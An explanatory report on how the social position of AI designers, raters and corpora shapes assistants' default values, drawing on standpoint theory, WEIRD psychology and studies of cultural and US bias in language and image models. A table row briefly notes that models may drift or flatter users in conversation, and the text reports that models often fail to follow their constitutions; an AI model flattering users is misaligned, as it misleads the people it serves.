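# Whose values should an AI serve when its designers are mostly Western, academic and male?

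## What is a designer's standpoint, and what is a default value?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many questions that have no single correct answer, for example how to deal with a difficult parent or what school is for. A useful reply has to favour some values over others, and the people who build the assistant influence which ones, whether or not they think about it. Philosophers, anthropologists and computer scientists have asked what follows when those builders have much the same nationality, education and gender.

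An anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound in the United States writes in The Jakarta Post about a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in faultless Indonesian and a fitting tone. It advised him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off his relatives if they did not respect his boundaries. The friend felt that something was off. In Indonesian family life, the anthropologist writes, consensus, harmony and the family as a group tend to count for more.

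This is a second-hand story about one conversation, so it illustrates a problem but does not measure it. The anthropologist then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both English and Indonesian. On education (*pendidikan* in Indonesian), the answers consistently focused on individual development, autonomy, critical thinking and the job market, and mostly left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian schooling has traditionally emphasised. The anthropologist also asked about *malu*, a word usually translated as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as closer to an awareness of one's place among other people, which a person might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models included this social side when asked to define the word. When a scenario merely used it, all three treated *malu* as a private emotion, and one typical answer recommended managing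 it through self-reflection and confidence-building.

### What makes a value a default

The models used the Indonesian idea of malu when asked, so it was evidently available to them, but they used something else when not asked. A *default value* is a value that a model's answers favour when neither the user nor the task specifies one.

"Value" here describes behaviour. An assistant values autonomy if, over many answers, it tends to favour autonomy when that conflicts with something else, such as family harmony. Anyone can check this by reading the answers, and it doesn't settle whether the system cares about anything.

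A value that the user asks for is not a default. If the friend had asked how to settle the quarrel in a way his grandmother would approve of, the deference to elders in the reply would have been his choice. A task can also specify a value, since someone who wants help with a non-disclosure agreement has already decided that secrecy matters.

A default value is also different from a factual error. If the reply had given the wrong year for Indonesian independence, a reader could correct it from any reference book, but no reference book settles whether a man should stop speaking to his brother. The two are sometimes hard to separate. Reading *malu* as private embarrassment is partly a mistake about an Indonesian word, which a better dictionary might fix. Treating the feeling as something to get over is a value, and an AI could easily keep treating it that way after the mistake was fixed.

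Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that a "neutral" register is itself a position, and the family dispute suggests why. If the assistant had asked the friend what mattered most to him, the question would have sounded neutral, but it would still have reflected the autonomy default by treating his individual preference as the thing to find out. Still, defaults differ in how much they pressure the user. A reply that lays out two courses of action applies less pressure than one that suggests cutting off the family.

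An assistant's foreign values may be harder to notice than those in a foreign film. The anthropologist considers the objection that people used to reading foreign media through their own values might do the same with an assistant, and cites Brian Larkin's research in Kano, in northern Nigeria, where Muslim viewers reinterpreted Bollywood films through an Islamic moral lens. But those viewers knew that the films came from India, whereas an assistant's advice comes in the user's own language, in what feels like an attentive conversation, with no visible place of origin. The friend in Indonesia noticed anyway, but one case doesn't show how many users would.

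### How an assistant is made

Developers begin with a corpus, a very large collection of text, and train a model to predict how text continues. English dominates many of these collections. The Jakarta Post reports that it made up about 89.7 percent of the training text for Meta's LLaMA 2, an older model. The makers of the major commercial models do not publish equivalent breakdowns. Developers then pay people, called raters, to compare or label the model's answers, and train the model further towards the answers that raters prefer. Many developers also guide training with a specification, a written description of how the model should behave, which some call a constitution or model spec. Finally, the company that offers the assistant usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message and that the user normally never sees.

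Somebody makes choices at each of these stages. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the position of the creators, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour the system enacts. They give the example of C4, a corpus whose makers tried to filter out harmful content but also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Knowing what the makers intended would not have revealed that. Default values are part of enacted behaviour, so a specification is evidence of what a developer wanted but only weak evidence of what users get.

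They also cite a finding that contextual framing accounts for about 90 percent of the variance in models' answers to political-compass questionnaires, which place a respondent on political axes. If that holds more widely, a default value has meaning only in relation to the conditions under which someone observed it. "Claude favours autonomy" is shorthand for a claim about how one version of Claude, with one system prompt, answers one kind of question.

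### Three claims about knowledge and social position

A person's *social position* is their place in society, including their nationality, gender, class, education and profession. Loosely, a *standpoint* is the outlook that comes with such a position, so every designer has one. Standpoint theorists use the word more strictly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces their idea to Hegel, who argued that the relation between master and slave is better understood from the slave's side, and to Marx, Engels and Lukács, who made a similar argument about workers and owners. In the 1970s feminist scholars began to extend the argument to women and men. Their theory makes at least three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others.

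The most modest claim is that knowledge is *situated*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* defines situated knowledge as knowledge that reflects the knower's particular perspective. In Terri Elliot's example, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another, in a wheelchair, sees a flight of stairs and no ramp. Neither is wrong about the building. Position also affects knowledge over longer periods, since social structures regulate what people attend to and so help form what they are able to know (Milanovich, 2025).

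In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) explains why ordinary scientific care does not remove the effect. Repeating an experiment with different researchers tends to expose the values on which they differ, because the results vary with the observer while the phenomenon stays the same. It does not expose values that all the researchers share, so the assumptions of the whole community remain. The same problem arises in AI when a developer judges the quality of ratings by how often raters agree. If the raters have similar backgrounds, the developer cannot tell from high agreement alone whether the answers are good or the raters share a blind spot.

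Standpoint theorists also claim that people have to *achieve* a standpoint in the strict sense. Nancy Hartsock (1983), in *The Feminist Standpoint*, adapted Marx's analysis of class to the sexual division of labour. Hartsock argued that women's lives differ systematically from men's because of the work women do in providing subsistence and as mothers. One can begin to construct a feminist standpoint from these differences, but completing it takes collective political struggle and analysis. Harding writes that "Female feminists are made, not born", and points out that Hegel was not a slave and that Marx, Engels and Lukács were not proletarians. The historian of science Donna Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, warns against romanticising the view from below, because seeing from there takes skill and the outlooks of subjugated people need critical examination like anyone else's.

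A company can quickly change the social positions on its staff by hiring more women, or more Indonesians, but that alone does not give it a standpoint in the strict sense, least of all if the new employees went to the same universities and have to meet the same targets. By the same reasoning, a male engineer from California can learn to start from somebody else's life, though Harding's conditions are demanding. He has to learn to listen, study other people's histories and look critically at his own part in their disadvantage.

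The most disputed claim is that some positions give an *epistemic advantage*, a better starting point for finding certain things out. Harding borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Societies assign women much of the work of caring for people's bodies and the places they live, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better women do the caring, the less it looks like work to the men who benefit, so those men have little reason to ask why it falls to women. A researcher who starts from women's lives meets that question immediately. Harding claims only that marginal lives supply problems and research agendas, and she writes that the solutions may lie elsewhere, for instance in policymakers' conduct.

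Alison Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, limits the claimed advantage further. By her account, everyone in the debate agrees that a viable standpoint theory cannot assume that all women share an essence, or that oppressed people automatically know better. Whether a position helps depends on the inquiry, and gender may matter less than something else. Wylie would judge a position by whether the claims people reach from it fit the evidence, cohere and explain more than rival claims do. This makes the advantage something one can check, though critics dispute even this version.

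The modest claim about situated knowledge is enough to make a designer's position relevant to an assistant's defaults. The argument that particular other people should be consulted because they see better also needs the claim about advantage. Even that may not be enough, because Harding's argument concerns knowledge of nature and society. A woman who lives under a rule may well know better than the person who wrote it what it does to her, but a further argument is needed to show that she is also the better judge of what is good.

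### Strong objectivity and the god trick

None of these writers gives up on objectivity. Harding thinks the usual notion is too weak because it leaves the researchers out of the investigation. She calls for *strong objectivity*, in which researchers treat their own position as part of the evidence and examine it with the same critical methods they apply to what they study. She also denies that objectivity requires removing every value, because she thinks values that advance democracy have led to less distorted results. For an AI developer, strong objectivity would mean studying the company's own staff, raters and choice of test questions alongside the model. It would also mean bringing in outsiders, because Harding holds that the most critical study of a community has to start from the lives of people it has marginalised.

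Haraway calls the contrasting error the *god trick*, the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere". She applies the label to relativism too, because a person who declares all viewpoints equally good claims to be everywhere at once and is just as hard to hold to account.

Murray-Rust and colleagues find both forms in discussions of AI. Vendors take the view from nowhere when they present their models as impartial tools with no position of their own. Neuman defends the view from everywhere, arguing that a language model contains representations of many social identities without inhabiting any of them, and so offers a moral standpoint that no individual could have. This idea deserves to be taken seriously, and calling it a god trick does not refute it. The malu test is a better reply. The models tested contained the Indonesian understanding of the word but did not use it when a scenario called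 for it, which shows that a model can contain many perspectives and still answer from a fairly narrow range of them.

### Bias, opinion and identity

Much of the research on AI and culture uses the word "bias", which at root means deviation from a standard. The word works well where the standard is explicit. The Indonesian pronoun *dia* covers both "he" and "she", so a translation that always makes the doctor "he" adds a gender that the original doesn't specify, and researchers can count how often this happens. The family dispute has no comparable standard. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that people who call a system biased often leave the "relative to what" unspoken, and they cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82 percent of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it.

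Where there is no agreed standard for judging a model biased, some researchers prefer the word *positionality*, which means the position from which someone studies, builds or says something, and its influence on the result. Social scientists often include a positionality statement in their work, saying who they are and how that may have shaped it. A developer who hears that a model is biased will look for a defect to remove, while one who hears that it has a position may ask whose position it is and who has had a chance to object. "Bias" is still the better word wherever someone can state the standard, because departures from that standard can be usefully measured.

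A standpoint is also more than an opinion. The designers of one assistant can disagree about taxation, religion and whether adults owe obedience to their parents, and still agree without discussion that the way to help with a family quarrel is to find out what the individual wants. A standpoint has more to do with which questions come up than with how people answer them, so a poll of the designers' opinions could miss it. Identity differs from both because it places a person in a category, such as woman, Indonesian or engineer. Haraway denies that belonging to a category produces knowledge. In her view, one has to take up a critical position, including towards oneself.

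### What "Western", "academic" and "male" might each contribute

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the populations that behavioural research samples most. The usual description of AI's designers as mostly Western, academic and male overlaps with WEIRD and adds gender. It combines several social positions, and each suggests its own hypothesis about default values.

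The obvious candidate for a "Western" default is individual autonomy, as in the advice to the Indonesian friend. A comparison in the Jakarta Post article supports this. Asked about a disagreement at work, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing to preserve harmony, while Western models recommend direct, private correction. But Chinese and American models differ in both their training text and their designers, and a better test would keep one of these fixed. The article mentions SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asia whose developers started from an American model and added regional vocabulary and cultural information. The article's author thinks the American logic persists. If so, the nationality of a model's later developers may matter less than the model they started from.

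The designers' academic background might lead them to trust explicit principles and argument. People who have spent years writing papers may find it natural to guide a model with a document of stated principles, and to rate highly an answer that lists considerations and reasons from them. A village elder asked about a family quarrel might instead name the uncle who should speak first. Harding writes more pointedly that only members of powerful groups could imagine that all rational creatures, past, present and future, should prefer their standards. The influence of academic training is still a suspicion, since people outside universities also argue from principles, and religious law is full of them.

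The hypothesis about "male" is that a mostly male group of designers will produce a model that favours impartial rules over care. Suppose a user asks whether to give up her job to look after her father. The model could sensibly answer in terms of fair shares among siblings, or it could begin with what this father needs from this daughter. The hypothesis predicts that it will lean towards the first answer. Smith's account of care work suggests a mechanism, since people have less reason to think about caring when others do it for them.

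Harding herself raised a serious difficulty with this in 1986. Wylie reports that Harding noticed a close resemblance between the traits theorists were attributing to women and those that advocates of a pan-African world view claimed for African men and women. The apparent difference between men and women may therefore be a difference between people who hold power and the people they rule, or between Western elites and most other people. An assistant that favours rules over care would fit "male", "Western" and "academic" equally well. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare, for example, ratings given by female professors in Boston with ratings given by men in Kano who never went to university.

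## How do the people who build a model shape its defaults?

Several groups with different social positions build a model, although the phrase "Western, academic and male" suggests a single group of designers. Company staff choose the training text and write the specification. Raters, often in other countries, compare the model's answers. Product teams, some at other companies, write the system prompt. Long before this, a vast number of people wrote the training text without knowing that a model would learn from it.

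The raters are the easiest group to describe. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, cite a 2018 report on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which found that 75 percent of the workers were from the United States and 16 percent from India. Developers of assistants have also recruited elsewhere. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Kenyans who rated responses for a dollar an hour. Michael Ryan, a graduate student at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) that the annotators for English-language models often come from Southeast Asia. (HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI.)

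The people who write the rules are harder to describe. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that published statements about a model's creators tend to be about people in weaker positions, such as annotators and users, while vendors present their corporate values instead. Mihalcea and colleagues believe that AI is about as narrow as the psychology research that prompted the WEIRD acronym, particularly in who develops it and who benefits.

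Designers can also be mostly male without being Western. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) report in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* that most of the people who built the Bengali datasets they examined identified as male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. A country that replaces Western designers by building its own language technology may still rely mostly on men.

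### The layers of a model

Murray-Rust and colleagues offer a matrix for distinguishing these groups. Its rows are the layers of a system, from the world's texts at the bottom to the user's conversation at the top. Its columns are the creators' position, the intended behaviour and the enacted behaviour. The table below simplifies the matrix and leaves out the world's texts, which nobody designs.

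| Layer | Who makes the choices | Where they state their intentions | How the outcome can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | People who run web crawlers and write filters | Datasheets and licences | A filter strips out a dialect |
| Training | Rule-writers, raters and safety teams | Constitutions, model specs, model cards | The model does not follow its constitution |
| System prompt | Product teams and client companies | Seldom in public | The model's own position persists beneath a persona |
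| Application | Interface designers and subject experts | Design guidelines, "AI-generated" labels | Displayed confidence changes how far users rely on an answer, whether or not it is accurate |
| Conversation | The user | Usually nowhere | The model drifts, or flatters the user |

The people who build a model state their intentions at most layers, but they tend to claim neutrality. Most evidence of what a system does comes from outsiders. Murray-Rust and colleagues say that each layer *inherits* material from the one below, and they call it a *rupture* when the lower material breaks through, as when a model recites a passage from its training text that its developers had tried to suppress.

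Because of this inheritance, nobody can tell from a finished answer which group is responsible for it. The advice to the friend in Indonesia to consider cutting off his family could have come from American self-help books in the corpus, from a rule about respecting users' choices, or from raters who liked decisive answers. Finding out which requires evidence about each stage of the model's development.

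### Choosing the text

Developers collect most training text by copying web pages, which leaves out people who are not online. According to Mihalcea and colleagues, 37 percent of the world's population has limited or no internet access. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that its makers did not intend for this use. Developers then decide which sites and languages to include, and whether to keep hate speech, pornography and political rhetoric. These decisions can have effects that nobody stated or perhaps even wanted. For example, the C4 filter removed text in African-American English along with harmful content.

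Some developers choose a corpus to take a position. Te Hiku Media builds Māori language models under a licence that treats the text as *taonga*, a treasure that the community governs. The developers of the Dutch model GPT-NL chose training data to give the model a European viewpoint. So a corpus doesn't have to reflect whatever is most common on the web, although building one that doesn't takes extra work.

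Mihalcea and colleagues distinguish *knowledge bias*, which comes from the text a model learns from, from *alignment bias*, which comes from the later training that teaches it how to use what it has learned. A lack of knowledge can't fully explain the *malu* answers, but that doesn't show that later training caused them. Even before that training, a model might treat *malu* as a private emotion because most stories about embarrassment in its corpus do.

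### From a rule to a rating

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are specifications in this report's sense, so they belong under intended behaviour. A specification writer who wants a model to be even-handed on contested values has to decide which questions are contested. A writer who assumes that adults make their own decisions may list abortion and gun control as matters of reasonable disagreement but never think to add whether adults should obey their parents. The writers' standpoint is therefore likely to matter most on questions that the specification doesn't mention.

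Rule-writers' influence also has limits. According to research reviewed by Murray-Rust and colleagues, models commonly fail to follow their constitutions, perhaps partly because a written rule has to pass through other people's work before it affects an answer.

Rating instructions can override the raters' own values. Suppose a company in California tells raters to prefer whichever answer better supports the user's independence. A rater in Nairobi may think that a son should make peace with his father, but she has to mark down an answer that says so. Her rating then reflects the company's values rather than her own. If the instruction had said only "choose the more helpful answer", she could have relied more on her own views. Even then, a rater who earns a small sum per task, and who might lose work if her ratings look odd, has a reason to guess what the client wants.

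Recruiting raters from more countries therefore changes a model's values only as far as the instructions and working conditions let those raters disagree. This may help explain how a model can drift towards Western values even though many of its raters live in Southeast Asia. Ryan suspects that part of the annotation process is biased, but leaves the question to future work.

### What a majority vote does

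Raters disagree, and a developer may settle the matter by asking several people about each item and keeping the majority's choice. Suppose 70 percent of the people in the rater pool prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer answer B, and the developer picks five of them at random for each item. B wins when three, four or five of the five prefer it:

P(B wins) = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 ≈ 0.163

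If five randomly chosen raters judge each item and the majority decides, a preference that 30 percent of raters hold wins about 16 percent of the items. With three raters per item it would win about 22 percent, and with eleven only about 8 percent. Adding raters filters out mistakes, as the developer wants, but it also filters out a minority's different view of what children owe their parents.

The next step can widen the gap. Developers often use the ratings to train a *reward model*, a program that scores each answer. In the usual formula, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other. If 70% of individual ratings favor A, its score exceeds B's by ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Majority verdicts favor A 83.7% of the time, which nearly doubles the difference to ln(0.837/0.163), or about 1.64. The developer then trains the assistant to produce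 answers that score well. If nothing restrained that training, the assistant would always give answer A, whether or not the ratings were put to a majority vote, and never the answer that three raters in ten preferred.

In the arithmetic, everyone in the pool is equally likely to prefer B. But the 30 percent may be mostly the same people from item to item, such as the Muslims in a mostly non-Muslim pool. They would win votes when they agree with everyone else and be outvoted mostly on questions where their religion makes a difference. Those are the questions on which a developer who recruited them for variety needed their views.

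### Deciding what counts as a good result

Evaluation comes after training and influences which version of a model the public gets. Mihalcea and colleagues use an invented case to show how it can go wrong. A developer called Aarav wants to use an AI teaching tool in Indian villages. The tool has good test results, but the people who designed the tests measured individual achievement and competition, the same things the tool was built around. The pupils are used to working together and sharing success, so they get little from it.

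The case is fictional, but the same problem can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. When the same kind of people write the specification and the tests, a model with their blind spots will pass those tests.

### Instructions the user never sees

According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, companies generally keep system prompts secret, and most platforms instruct their models to conceal them. Research on image generators indicates what hidden text can do, because their results can sometimes be compared with and without it.

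Many image generators use a language model to interpret the user's request. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) compares these systems with and without their default system prompt. Removing the prompt significantly reduced the number of demographic words in the text that the researchers decoded from the system's interpretation of a request. For requests about occupations, the demographic details in that text matched those in the finished image 64 percent of the time. Using a language model made the systems follow the user's wording more closely than older ones did, but it also made them more stereotyped.

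Some commercial image generators rewrite the user's request before drawing anything. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audited this step in OpenAI's DALL-E-3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen-4. Users typically can't turn it off, and the web versions don't show it. The researchers wrote 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", and submitted each one in English with no country named, then again for 31 combinations of language and place, such as Italian with "in Italy" added.

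For each place they measured how far the rewritten request moved away from the rewritten version with no country. They converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, called embeddings, and calculated

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

so that a score of 0 means the two texts point in the same direction. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, and the United Kingdom came next, with 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with requests in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E-3. A living room with no stated location was, in effect, closest to an American one. Some of the difference may come from translation, because the requests for Finland were in Finnish while the comparison text was in English. That can't explain why Britain scored higher than the United States.

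A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a Finnish living room should look different from an American one. Urman and colleagues therefore also looked for *flattening*, in which the system inserts the same few words whatever the subject. It added "snow", "pine" and "birch" to requests about Finnish advertising, politics and family life. For Switzerland it added "chalet" and "fondue", for Egypt "pyramid" and "sphinx", and for Mexico "sombrero" and "mariachi".

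To test whether the rewriting caused the clichés in the images, the researchers gave both the original and the rewritten requests to two other image generators without a rewriting step. Kangaroos for Australia and pubs for Britain became distinctive only with the rewritten requests. India was a partial exception, because the generators added bindis and dhotis even with the original requests. The test covered four English-speaking contexts and one rewriting system, with a smaller supporting study of Switzerland, so the evidence that rewriting causes the clichés is much stronger for Australia than for Egypt.

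These results fit the idea that designers treat their own surroundings as normal, since OpenAI and Google are both American. "Western" describes the pattern less well, because Swiss and Nordic contexts are also Western and had the highest flattening scores. Flattening seems to depend on distance from the United States.

The audit's choice of places also reflects where its authors work. Eight of the ten work in Zurich and one in Helsinki, and their list includes Switzerland in three languages and Finland in two but barely covers sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Urman and colleagues explain that they needed native speakers to check the translations. They calculated their scores with a formula rather than relying on their own impressions, but a team in Nairobi would have chosen different places and might have found a different country at the top.

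### What changes during training

If a model's defaults came only from the corpus, they should be present before the model is trained on instructions and ratings. Three groups of researchers have compared models before and after that training.

Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang at Stanford studied nine languages, English as spoken in the United States, India and Nigeria, and opinions in seven countries on questions such as whether divorce is morally acceptable. Stanford HAI reports that they found current alignment processes unintentionally steer many models towards Western tastes and values. They also gave models descriptions of everyday things in different varieties of English. A Nigerian speaker described chicken as what people eat with their jollof rice around Christmas, while an American described it as something that "can be made into strips". A model that understands American English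 better will serve its speakers better, even if its answers on moral questions favour no country's views.

For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (2026), Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados wrote 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life in a place, translated them into 24 languages, and told eight commercial and open models to choose the place themselves. Depending on the model, 43 to 78 percent of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. In the remaining answers, five models referred most often to Japan, two to the United States, and one to both equally often.

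The models' frequent mentions of Japan are hard to explain with a simple theory that models reflect their makers, since none of the eight comes from a Japanese company. Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, mentioned Japan 1,861 times outside Japanese-language questions and the United States 483 times. One possible but untested explanation is that people who write about "culture" for an international audience like to use Japan as their example, in which case the default reflects an outsider's idea of an interesting place.

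The same researchers then compared models, in English only, before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests. They scored how evenly each model's answers were spread over places, from 0 if it always mentioned the same place to 1 if it mentioned every place equally often. After tuning, the score fell for seven of the eight models and rose from 0.70 to 0.71 for the other. The tuned models often mentioned more countries in total, but their answers were concentrated more heavily on a few of them.

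An intermediate version of OLMo, a family of open models, shows that most of the change came with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. In one OLMo model the score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and then hardly moved. Somebody selects those examples, so this is fairly direct evidence that builders' choices, and not only the corpus, shape a model's defaults. But the untuned models had to complete a sentence while the tuned ones answered a question, which may account for some of the difference. Choosing Japan as an example is also not the same as holding a value.

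Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, studied facts, which makes right and wrong easier to define. They asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency telephone number or the legal drinking age, without naming one. Since some countries share an answer with the United States by coincidence, they subtracted the expected overlap:

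US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share expected from local answers

In languages other than English, responses included the American answer 50 percent of the time on average, against an expected 26 percent, a bias of 24 percentage points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4. Google's Gemini marked the responses, but marking by an OpenAI model produced nearly the same pattern, which reduces the concern that Gemini's own defaults skewed the results.

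Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the US bias in every family of models they compared, but tended to reduce the bias between countries that share a language, such as Spain and Honduras. They think both changes occur because tuning for helpfulness leads models to list several possible answers. This makes answers for smaller countries more likely to appear, but the extra answer is very often the American one. The more answers a model added after tuning, the more its US bias grew, with a correlation of 0.95. The most common problem, in 17.5 percent of responses, was an unnecessary American addition to a correct local answer. Only 6.5 percent of responses replaced the local answer altogether.

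A developer can train a model to be inclusive and still end up with American material in an answer to a Korean, even though nobody wanted it there. The tests of Japan and of telephone numbers don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A model tends to pick Japan when it has to choose a culture to talk about, but when it has to say how things normally work, it often adds how they work in America. The second habit resembles the designers' standpoint more closely, because a standpoint consists largely of assumptions people don't think of as choices.

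### Do models resemble their creators?

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from eight countries, including six American, four Chinese and three Russian ones. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They chose this method over asking for political opinions because answers to questionnaires change with small changes in wording.

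Buyl and colleagues gave each model prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model that reply and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden, on a scale from very negative to very positive. They had tagged the figures with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, so they could calculate how favourably each model described the supporters of each position.

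Models and languages differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, and models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The figures whom the American models described much more favourably were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those whom the Chinese models described more favourably were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

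This shows that models from different places have different political defaults. It is harder to say whether the *creators* cause the difference, because at least three other things vary with the creators' nationality. One is the language of the question. The same model gives different assessments in different languages, and Buyl and colleagues note that the differences between regions look much like the differences between the regions' main languages. Their regional averages don't fully separate region from language, since a model that supports fewer languages contributes a different mix of languages to the average.

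A model's views may also come from its training text. A Chinese company may well use more Chinese text, and its model could absorb a favourable view of Chinese leaders from that text even if the engineers held the opposite view. Chinese companies also have to obey state rules on what a chatbot may say about politics, so a model's answers may reflect the government's position and be weak evidence of what its engineers believe. The Arab group has only two models, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, which is too few to separate the effect of the region from that of the company.

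Differences between models from one country are better evidence that companies' choices matter. American models differ significantly in how they assess figures associated with progressive values, and Buyl and colleagues say that the pattern matches popular beliefs about the companies' politics. These companies operate under the same federal law and can draw on the same English-language web. Their staff probably also have similar educations and a similar gender balance, so the differences more likely come from what a company's leaders want, or what they think their customers want, than from the social position of its engineers.

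Teuken, a German model, is further evidence of this. Its developers set out to reflect European values, and in French and Spanish it stood out at the progressive end of the main dimension. Deliberate design can evidently change a model's defaults, but this example doesn't show how much the designers' standpoint shapes them unintentionally.

### A study that looked for the link and did not find it

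Das and colleagues directly tested the connection between developers' demographics and a model's defaults. They found 19 Bengali datasets for sentiment analysis, in which a program rates how positive or negative a text is, and used each one to fine-tune two existing language models, which gave them 38 models. They then gave the models similar sentences that differed in whether they suggested a man or a woman, a Hindu or a Muslim, or someone from Bangladesh or India. In Bengali, names and kinship terms often indicate a person's religion, and the everyday word they use for water can too.

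Of the 38 models, 61 percent gave significantly higher scores to male identities and 24 percent to female ones. For religion, 61 percent favoured Muslim identities and 24 percent Hindu ones, and for nationality, 50 percent favoured Bangladeshis and 26 percent Indians. But Das and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between these biases and the demographic backgrounds of the people who built the datasets.

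How much this counts against the idea that designers' positions matter depends on what the study could have detected. The 38 models use only 19 datasets, each appearing twice, so the effective sample of developers is 19. By a standard approximation, a sample of that size has an 80 percent chance of revealing a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.6 or stronger. If the true correlation were 0.3, which would still be worth knowing about, a study of this size would miss it roughly three times in four. Treating all 38 models as independent would lower the threshold to about 0.44, but it would wrongly count each team of developers twice.

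The developers' similarity makes a link between a developer's background and a dataset's bias even harder to detect. If, for example, men had built 15 of the datasets and women four, the average bias of the two groups would have to differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, a very large difference, for the study to be likely to detect it. The result is therefore good evidence against a very strong link but weak evidence against a moderate one.

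Most of the developers were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, and most of the models that leaned at all leaned towards men, Muslims and Bangladeshis. If the developers' shared position caused this, comparing them with one another would reveal very little, because nearly all of them would have contributed the same bias. Harding's argument about shared values predicts this difficulty. The match doesn't prove that the developers caused the bias, however. By Das and colleagues' figures, about 70 percent of Bengalis are Muslim and 57 percent are Bangladeshi, so ordinary Bengali text might lean the same way whoever collected it, but population shares can't explain the advantage for men.

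The study found that models based on BanglaBERT, which was trained specifically for Bengali, were generally less biased than those based on the multilingual mBERT, although every dataset produced bias on at least one of the three dimensions. Das and colleagues conclude that bias often arises from the combination of a dataset and a starting model. A team in Dhaka that builds on mBERT inherits decisions that other people made about dozens of languages at once, and a record of the team's gender, religion and nationality would not show those decisions.

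## What goes wrong when values are elicited from Western, educated or male samples?

Like the Bengali developers, the people psychologists study have long been too similar. This matters because AI developers who want to know what people value use psychologists' tools, such as surveys, ratings and moral dilemmas, and often recruit the same kinds of people.

### The WEIRD finding

*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) asks how far results from the usual participants in psychology studies hold for everyone else. It cites a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68 percent of participants came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12 percent of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67 percent of the American samples were entirely undergraduates on psychology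 courses. Researchers seem to recruit where they work, since 73 percent of first authors were at American universities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still puts the American share of participants at 70 percent.

Henrich and his co-authors collected studies that gave the same test to several populations. They compared industrialised with small-scale societies, Western with other industrialised countries, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. They left out personal values, because researchers already expect those to vary, and looked at traits that psychologists had assumed everyone shares. Even on these traits, Westerners were often at the extreme end of the range.

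The best-known case comes from economic games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of real money with an anonymous partner. The partner can accept the split or refuse it, which leaves both players with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer. Players in industrialised countries, most of them students, typically offer 40 to 50 percent and often refuse less than about 30 percent. Some theorists took this as evidence of an evolved human sense of fairness. Researchers later ran such games in 23 small-scale societies. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and didn't refuse them. In almost half of the societies, people also became more willing to refuse as offers grew too generous, which nobody had seen in students.

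In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give a partner, who can't refuse the offer. Among 15 societies, American adults gave the most, nearly twice as much as Hadza foragers in Tanzania or the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. But American first-year students gave away only 32 percent of the money on average, compared with 47 percent for adults in Missouri. Researchers who studied only students would therefore misjudge Americans as well as everyone else.

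Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accept that recruitment is badly unbalanced but doubt that the games reveal deep psychological differences. They suggest that people in different places interpret the games differently. One player may see a gift that creates an obligation where another sees a windfall to share. Whether the difference is in psychology or interpretation, a developer who had only the American results would predict Tsimane behaviour wrongly. But if Baumard and Sperber are right, the developer would also be wrong to conclude that the Tsimane care less about fairness.

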